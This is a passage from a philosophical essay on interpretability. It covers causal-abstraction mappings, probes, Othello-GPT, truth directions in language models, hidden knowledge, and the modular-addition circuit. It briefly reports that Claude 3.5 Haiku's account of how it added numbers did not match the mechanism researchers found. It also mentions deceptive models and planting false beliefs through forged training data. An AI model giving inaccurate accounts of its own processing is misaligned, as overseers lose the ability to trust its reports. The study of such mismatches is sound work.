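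The proof needs five assumptions. The two most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that in every layer some pattern of activations would produce each output. The others are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from the activations, compute whatever the algorithm calls for, and write back activations that lead to the right output. Someone free to choose any mapping can therefore match the network to any algorithm that solves the task.

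Sutter and colleagues also tried this on real networks, the Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm solves this by checking the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, it passed the interchange test perfectly on untrained models with random weights. It also fitted two small models that never learned the task, though less well once they were fully trained. The algorithm cannot explain how these models perform the task, because they don't perform it, so the mapping must have supplied the solution.

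The flexible mapping did badly on test sentences containing names that were not in its own training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether a mapping works on new cases, although their mappings had worked on new sentences with familiar names. They also tried linear mappings, which can only combine activations by weighted sums. These fit almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their success rose and fell roughly with the model's ability. That is some reason to trust them more, but they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned a little of the task too.

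### Narrowing the choice

If Lewis was right, researchers faced with rival interpretations should look for further principles that rule some of them out. Many researchers accept only linear mappings because they hypothesize that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction only where there is reason to believe the hypothesis. There is good evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings can also mislead, by linking causally unconnected features that together imitate a variable the researcher hoped to find. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

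Another principle is to distrust any method that finds an explanation even where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard statistical analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating each analysis on the same network with random weights. The flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues would fail this check.

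*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes two reasons why many explanations can fit. Sometimes the evidence is too limited to choose between them, and allowing fewer kinds of explanation helps. At other times the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and researchers need more precise interventions to tell them apart. In the second case, two researchers who find different circuits may both be right.

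Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this sort in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and searched automatically for the circuit responsible. They ran the search 15 times for each model, varying how common the words in the task were. The 75 circuits had different connections, and those for common words looked different from those for rare ones. Yet connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of a whole circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, they also trained some small models to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

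So finding many circuits in a network does not show that it has many mechanisms. This makes the 85 circuits in the XOR network somewhat less of a problem. It helps less with the hundreds of interpretations of each circuit, because they disagree about what the same units stand for.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows why a theory of content should consider both information and use. He chose 12 neurons that strongly affected a small language model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Judged by use alone, the chosen neurons seem to have something to do with particular capitals, such as Paris. But when he gave them the activations they had for questions about other capitals, the model's preference did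 not change, because those activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to answer, but he found no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

Yavuz then used questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone, and in most cases the model then gave the intermediate answer, France in this example. He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group moved the model towards the intermediate answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each do the same. This happened mostly when the model's answer had been uncertain to begin with. A researcher who had found only one of these subsets could easily have concluded that it was the only place where the model stores the intermediate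 answer.

Facts about a system's training and surroundings rule out some interpretations. From these facts, we know that the XOR network's inputs are the two digits and that its output is supposed to show whether they differ. But training rewarded the network only for its final answer, so it gives us no reason to prefer one interpretation of the units in between over another.

### Does there have to be one right interpretation?

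Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if all we want is to predict and control what a system does. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons* takes this pragmatic view, treating an explanation as a simpler model used in place of the network to answer certain questions about it, including what would happen if we changed something.

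Even on the pragmatic view, an explanation needs a lot of testing. The two formulations of mechanics give the same predictions in every case, but two explanations of a network may give the same predictions in every case tried so far and different ones in the next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns researchers against going from "a circuit" to "the circuit", or from the prompts they tested to all prompts. But if an explanation keeps predicting correctly in new situations, a pragmatist will see no point in asking whether it is also the right one.

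Somebody who wants to attribute knowledge to a system wants to say what its states are about. Whether she has to choose between rival interpretations depends on what she wants to attribute. Every interpretation of the XOR network had to reproduce the network's answers, so under all of them its output shows whether the two inputs differ, and she can say this without choosing. She would have to choose before saying that the network first computes whether at least one input is 1. Lewis would tell her to look for another principle. But she may already have all the evidence there is, in which case there may be no fact about which interpretation is right.

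## When does information inside a network count as something the network knows?

An observer who has worked out what a state is about still has to show that the system knows it. Anyone who opens the case of the thermostat with the cut wire can still read the temperature from the strip, but the thermostat no longer uses that information. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have become good at reading information out of systems, and both have had to ask whether the systems use it.

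### Decoding a brain scan

In a typical decoding experiment, a volunteer lies in a scanner and looks at striped patterns tilted left or right. The scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers give a program most of the recordings, each labeled with the tilt the volunteer saw, and the program looks for a rule that separates left from right. They then test the rule on the remaining recordings. If it identifies the tilt more often than chance, they have decoded the tilt from the brain activity.

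When a program can decode information from recordings of brain activity, many neuroscientists take this as strong evidence that the activity represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this assumption the decoder's dictum. They argue that it is false because researchers rarely know which differences in the recordings the program uses.

They show this with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Neuroscientists have good independent evidence that V1 represents tilt, and programs decode tilt from it well, yet nobody is sure why the decoding works. Neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns too narrow for the scanner to distinguish, so each voxel should contain a mixture of all tilts. The programs may use slight imbalances in these mixtures, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the pictures.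 Some of these differences could be useful to a program but not to the brain.

Decoding can also point to the wrong brain area. In one study, a program identified the direction of movement with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5, an area that specialises in movement. A failure to decode information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Researchers could not decode which face a monkey was looking at from scans of one region, even though recordings from single neurons show that the region strongly represents the identity of faces.

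It helps to compare the decoding with what people do. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers had to tell shapes apart. A program could decode the type of shape from early visual areas and from a later one, but from the later area only on trials the volunteers got right. This suggests that their answers depended on the later area. Ritchie and colleagues still think this evidence isn't enough, because activity can accompany correct answers even if other regions must convert it into another form before it can affect behaviour. They want a model of how people use the activity that also predicts other things, such as how quickly people respond. In some experiments, people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from the program's dividing line between two categories.

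### Who receives the information?

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) trace the problem to how neuroscientists apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which describes a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. Neuroscientists who decode a scan treat themselves as the receiver. De-Wit and colleagues argue that they should instead ask what the rest of the brain can receive.

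Their example is a thermostat in which each pulse of current turns the heater on if it is off, and off if it is on. Someone who measured only the current would not know whether a pulse turned the heater on or off. Similarly, a neuron may fire vigorously whenever a certain object appears, but if its firing rate never affects anything else in the brain, the rate cannot be how the brain represents the object. The timing of the firing might represent it instead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) include the same requirement in their definition, under which a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey information about that thing to later regions that use the information to produce successful behaviour.

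De-Wit and colleagues also claim that there is no objective information, because an encrypted message is noise to anyone without the key. This seems overstated. A tree's rings are related to past droughts whether or not a botanist counts them. But the tree does not know about the droughts, and a botanist's success in reading the rings is no reason to think it does.

Researchers can alter a signal inside a network and observe what changes, whereas it is hard to follow a signal from one area of a brain to the next and check its effect there.

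### How to train a probe

A linear probe does for a network roughly what the decoding program does for a scan. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations show if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She runs a few thousand sentences through the model, records the activations h at one layer and labels each sentence. The probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

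P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b so that its probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on separate sentences, as in the standard set-up that *Conditional probing* (2021) describes, because a good fit on the training sentences could easily mislead her. If the layer has 512 activations and she trains on only 500 sentences, a linear probe can almost always fit every label, even if she assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

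Success on new sentences shows only that the activations contain the information in some form. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and under this assumption none is lost. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out the grammar by itself, as a linguist could from the printed sentence. Ritchie and colleagues quote a similar remark about the eye. The cells that send signals from the retina to the brain already carry all the information that vision can use, including whose face is in view, but nobody thinks that the retina recognises faces.

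Many researchers use only linear probes because these are too simple to compute much of the answer themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing* recommends always using the best probe available, because in terms of information, probing for a property is no different from learning to detect it. The disagreement is partly about what the probe is for. A powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, while a linear probe gives better evidence of whether the next layer could easily use it. However, even a linear probe may find a combination of activations that the next layer ignores.

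The labels can mislead as well. If all the plural sentences in the researcher's set happen to be long, the probe may learn to detect length. The wrong labels can also cause a probe to miss information that is in the network. For example, a network that tracks a board game might represent each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. The same activation would then correspond to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next, so a linear probe trained on colours would do badly, while one trained on "mine" and "theirs" would succeed.

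### A network that follows a board game

The best known attempt to show that a network uses the information that can be decoded from it involves the game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, so working out which moves are legal requires keeping track of the colours.

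*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one, but it never received a picture of the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% afterwards. Li and colleagues also trained another copy after removing every game that began with one particular move of the four possible. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on a test that included all four openings, so the network had not simply memorised games.

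They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer of units were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the trained network's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. This comparison matters because the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues tested could fit untrained language models perfectly. Here the more flexible probe reached its low error rate only on the trained network, so that low rate must have come mostly from the network's training.

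To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues altered it. Suppose that square E6 holds a white disc. They left the probe as it was and adjusted the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the same board with a black disc on E6, and α sets the size of the step. Changing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on unaltered activations from earlier in the game, so they repeated the adjustment in each layer up to the last. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions changed to suit it, which led them to conclude that the representation can be used, in certain situations, to control the network's moves. The receiver in this experiment is the rest of the network, as de-Wit and colleagues would want.

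Later work has strengthened the case. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) returned to the same trained network and reported linear representations in it, so the first linear probes probably did poorly because of the probes themselves or their labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the board representation came from the choice of labels. The best evidence that a network uses this representation is still the experiment that changed it.

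### What a belief has to do

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

She explains the last condition with an imagined mistake. A model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it classified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun, and the rest of the model then processes the word as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this condition out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone.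 But if the state could not be wrong, it would be hard to say what the researcher's explanation means.

Part of a system can carry information that the system doesn't use, as the botanist's tree rings do. A system can also depend on a part that carries little information about the answer. The language model couldn't name capital cities without the neurons that Yavuz found, but their activations were nearly the same whichever city was the answer.

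Harding was mainly concerned with properties such as being a noun. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more because they are looking for beliefs, or at least for states that work like beliefs. They want an internal mark that tags statements as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to output. They give four criteria, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

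- Accuracy: the mark is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the model does not mark a statement and its negation both as true, and marks rephrasings of a statement alike. The mark also has to work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: researchers can read the mark in the same way whether the statement is about cities or numbers.
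- Use: the model relies on the mark as one relies on a belief, so that its performance generally gets worse if someone makes the mark false.

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience, because researchers could do little with a mark they had to find again for each new subject. A system could track the truth piecemeal and still fail this test.

The table applies both sets of conditions to Othello-GPT.

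| Condition | How Othello-GPT does |
|---|---|
| Information, accuracy | Well: the best probe is wrong on 1.7% of squares |
| Use | Well: the predicted moves follow the altered board |
| Misrepresentation | Well: after an alteration, the network chooses moves for a board that does not exist |
| Coherence | Unclear: the probe must choose one state for each square, so it could not show a contradiction |
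| Uniformity | Hardly tested: the network has only one subject |

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, but much less that it has beliefs in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. This may be because their criteria are about statements, while the network's representation of the board is more like a map. A map can mislead someone who relies on it, even though it can't express "not" or "if".

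### Looking for truth in a language model

A more general tool than a probe for board states would let observers check which statements a language model treats as true. They could do this if the model's activations shifted in one particular direction, a "truth direction", for every such statement.

Herrmann and Levinstein report how some early attempts went wrong. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false and got high accuracy. But their lists contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and no negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to chance, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes must have detected something other than truth, perhaps whether the words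 belong together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do in both sentences.

Burns and colleagues relied on coherence instead of labels. This has a real advantage, because a researcher can test a probe for coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. In general, for any statement s:

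P(s) + P(not s) = 1

Many things other than the model's beliefs satisfy this equation. If P satisfies it, so does a rule that gives each statement s the probability 1 − P(s), which is wrong whenever P is right. Herrmann and Levinstein mention less contrived examples, such as what most Westerners believe, and say that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument. They also report that this method, like Azaria and Mitchell's, gave unreliable answers when sentences contained negations.

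Marks and Tegmark included more varied sentences and tested whether the model used the information. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, altered the activations that seemed to mark it as true, and checked whether the answer changed. But the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different when the statements were negated. One hypothesis they considered was that models represent truth separately for different kinds of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein count the difference as weak evidence against uniformity.

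Asking a model "true or false?" is also a narrow test of whether it uses a piece of information. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and then asking it what to take on a walk in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, the altered state affects its advice as a belief would. Such tests are hard to design in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would use them to say different things.

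Better probes will not remove a further difficulty. Researchers have to check a probe on statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and among these, the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to look up. A probe that had learned to detect scientific acceptance instead of truth would therefore pass every check. These properties no longer coincide on the questions people most want to ask, such as whether most of us would benefit from multivitamins, and there the probe would not show whether the model itself represents an answer as true.

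Editing a model's weights is another way to look for what it believes. Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit does well on use, since it changed the model's travel advice, but less well on coherence, since it failed with a reworded sentence. It is also weak evidence of where the model had stored the fact, because an edit can change a model's answers even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

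Chalmers distinguishes dispositional states from occurrent ones. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, while a judgement someone is making right now is occurrent. In a network, dispositional states would be in the weights and occurrent states in the activations. Othello-GPT's board is occurrent and exists only while the network processes a game, whereas Meng and colleagues were editing something dispositional. A researcher who wants to find a stored fact by probing therefore has to prompt the model with something that brings that fact into the activations.

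### Answers that a model never gives

The best evidence that a model can have stored a fact without being able to state it comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question by how well it ranks the possible answers. Take every pair made up of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and let a scoring method give each answer a number based on the model. Then:

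K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, the model counts as knowing the answer perfectly according to that method. An external method may use only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal method may also use its activations. If an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one, by a statistically significant margin, the model has hidden knowledge by this definition.

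Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions asking for somebody's spouse, the maker of a product, a musician's record label or the author of a book. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade every answer. Two of their external methods used the probability that the model would produce the answer. For a third, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "True". The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

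Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores from one of the models, Gemma 2.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
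| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model usually answers "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the others.

The probe did better than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For some questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. They put the share of such questions at 9% in one count and 7.2% in another.

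The probe cannot have supplied these facts, because it is a single set of weights trained on about 2,000 other questions, and Gekhman and colleagues made sure that those questions did not reveal the test answers. The information that distinguishes "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" must come from the model. The training has a possible flaw. The correct examples were the answers the model was most likely to give, while the incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so the probe might have learned to detect how likely the model is to give an answer. But that would not explain how the probe picks out correct answers that the model never gives.

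Whether this is hidden *knowledge* is less clear. K depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe gives "Volvo" a probability of 8% against 6.5% for "BMW Group". A person who thought both answers unlikely, but one slightly less so, would not claim to know that it was right, let alone know it perfectly. The definition also compares the probe with every possible external method, but Gekhman and colleagues could test only three. Asking whether an answer was true always worked better than the other two, so a different way of asking might close more of the gap. They also did not test whether the model knows related facts, such as that the B58 is a bus.

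De-Wit and colleagues would ask who receives the information. The probe receives it, and so does the experimenter who reads the probe's output. Gekhman and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the model's answers would change, so their experiment shows that the probe is accurate but doesn't test whether the model uses the information. The information could be like the tree's record of droughts, or it could be more like a word on the tip of someone's tongue, a comparison Gekhman and colleagues make themselves. People usually recognise such a word as soon as somebody says it, and the models can sometimes do something similar when asked whether an answer is true. In those cases the model uses the information to check an answer, though not to find one.

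People can use the information a probe finds, whether or not it counts as something the network knows. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among 1,000 answers to each question, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32% when they added the correct answer to the list by hand, which requires already knowing the answer.

### From belief to knowledge

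Only true beliefs can count as knowledge, so an observer who has found a belief-like state still has to find out whether it is true. On most accounts, it must also not be true by accident. Suppose Othello-GPT represents a black disc on E6 as white. A researcher who has not looked at the game picks a square at random, happens to choose E6, and flips the network's representation of it. The network now represents the square correctly and chooses its moves accordingly, but it is right by luck, and it would be odd to say that it knows the disc is black. In an ordinary game, its representation of the board is right because it computed the board from the moves, by a process that gets more than 98% of squares right. If reliability turns a true belief into knowledge, that representation looks like a good candidate.

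A language model's reliability varies much more from fact to fact. The three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested answered about one question in five correctly on the first attempt. For 44% of the questions, at least one of 1,000 attempts was correct, but a model that is right once in a thousand attempts may well be guessing. The same model could be very reliable about capital cities, so it makes little sense to ask whether its answers in general amount to knowledge.

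The source of a belief matters too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that developers control a model's evidence and could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs. For example, they could train a model on a music encyclopaedia that a forger has filled with invented record labels, one of which happens to be correct. The model's state for that fact could be true, coherent and in regular use, with exactly the same weights behind it as if the encyclopaedia had been genuine. As with the identical models on Earth and Twin Earth, an observer would have to check the training text to tell the two cases apart and learn that one model was right only by luck.

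Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, holds that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because, at a fundamental level, it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and in the process people came to track the truth about many things. The reply shows that predicting sequences is compatible with knowing things, though Herrmann and Levinstein are careful not to claim that any language model has beliefs. Othello-GPT gives their reply some support, because it only predicts sequences but keeps track of a board to do so.

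At the other extreme, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing the world only means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from doing so. That conditional is true, but the examples of the retina and the tree rings make its premise hard to accept. Gekhman and colleagues use "know" nearly as freely, because their definition requires only a good ranking of answers. They and Shanahan could agree about everything that happens inside a model and still disagree about whether it knows who makes the B58.

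Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by using the term "generalised propositional attitudes". A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or wanting that something is the case, and many people think only a creature with a mind can have one. The generalised kind includes any state that represents how things are or how they should be, whether or not a mind is involved. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it should be 70. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings also counts, although it is nothing like a sentence. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board presumably would too.

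An observer who uses the neutral vocabulary still has much to establish. A probe might show that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, but they would be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when she has the whole proposition, she has to find out whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers does not offer a neutral substitute for "knows", but one is easy to construct from the conditions above. An observer could report that Othello-GPT has an accurate model of the board, that it reliably produces this model from the moves, and that it uses the model to choose the next move. Shanahan could accept all of that without granting that the network knows anything.

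## What do the best-explained computations show about what a network knows?

Researchers can explain only a small part of what most networks do, but they have worked out a few computations in detail. The best known is modular addition, which a small network learned from examples. Researchers have also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply did not match the mechanism they had found.

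### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. To add two numbers modulo p, you add them normally, divide by p and keep the remainder. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the test pairs right. Researchers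 call this delayed success "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by turning. Each number a becomes an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then combines the coordinates of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

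cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest.

In a toy version with p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 0 to 6 are about 51.4 degrees apart on a circle. Turning three steps and then five covers 411.4 degrees, a full circle plus one step, so you end up at 1 without computing a remainder. The table gives each candidate's score for 3 + 5 at three frequencies.

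| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

At k = 1, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the right answer's neighbours, 0 and 2. At k = 2, they are 4 and 5. Because different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies, adding the scores gives the right answer a much higher total than the others. Adding matters more with 113 numbers, because at k = 1 the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

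The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula for the scores explains 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely follow a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these units' activations with values calculated from sines and cosines, the network's accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's performance much worse, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

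Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit as it formed. During the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised the training pairs. The circuit then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while the test results stayed poor. They improved only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. Around pass 9,000, then, the network already had a general method for adding numbers, though the method did not yet determine its answers. An observer who saw only the test results at that point would have concluded that the network could not add numbers it had not seen.

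The researchers learned how this network adds, but they learned no arithmetic, since they already knew how to add. That knowledge also helped them a lot, because they knew which numbers had gone in and what the sum should be, and so could check whether a given activation followed the cosine of the sum.

### A second way to add

Another network can give the same answers by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. It requires the network to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism, the part that moves information between positions in the input. When Zhong and colleagues kept the attention the same for every input, the network learned another method, which they called the "Pizza".

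The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The method has a weakness. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums differ. The formula for the Pizza's scores therefore contains an extra factor, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

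|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all sum to 1. At k = 1, the Clock would give the right answer a score of 1 in each case, while the Pizza would give it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. An observer can therefore tell the methods apart from their scores, even when the final answers are the same. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got only a third of the sums right with one circle but 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

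Unlike the rival interpretations of the XOR network, these two explanations make different predictions, so researchers can choose between them. To say where a network is likely to go wrong, an observer needs to know which method it uses.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extended the original account to a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The model had learned to do modular addition with pictures, using the same trigonometric identities. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which looks at how networks learn related operations, limited the account by noting that the use of waves is specific to modular addition. Even when researchers know exactly what a network has learned to do, they cannot assume they know how it does it.

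### Does the network know trigonometry?

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied computes with sines and cosines, but it doesn't obviously know any trigonometry. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as using sines and cosines to represent numbers as rotations and to combine those rotations. Any system that marks positions on a circle by two coordinates will use numbers that a mathematician would call a cosine and a sine. Similarly, nobody thinks a slide rule knows what a logarithm is, though it multiplies by adding lengths proportional to logarithms.

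The case that the network knows the mathematics it uses is stronger than the case for the slide rule, whose maker worked out the scales, or for Polanyi's cyclist, whose path fits a formula that may correspond to nothing in her head. Researchers can find separate activations in the network that correspond to terms in the formula. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the middle layer except the terms that the trigonometric identities call for, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 77%. So trigonometry describes the steps the network takes, and departures from it are mostly noise.

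Still, the trigonometric identities hold for every angle, whereas the network has only 113 positions at each frequency. It cannot use what it has learned to find the side of a triangle. Training also corrected it only for wrong sums, so a slightly inaccurate cosine would count as a mistake only because it might lead to a wrong sum. It therefore seems better to say that the network knows how to add modulo 113, and that trigonometry is the researchers' way of describing how it adds.

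The Pizza supports this reading. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can use algorithms that do not depend on trigonometric identities. Yet Zhong and colleagues describe the Pizza with a formula that contains two cosines. If every network describable with cosines knew trigonometry, a network that uses the Pizza would know it too, even though it never performs the multiplications in the identities.

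### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, credit the modular addition network with more than a skill. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding that a network might have.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in pictures and in descriptions that never name it. When they raised its activation far above its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the model uses this feature somewhat as people use a concept.

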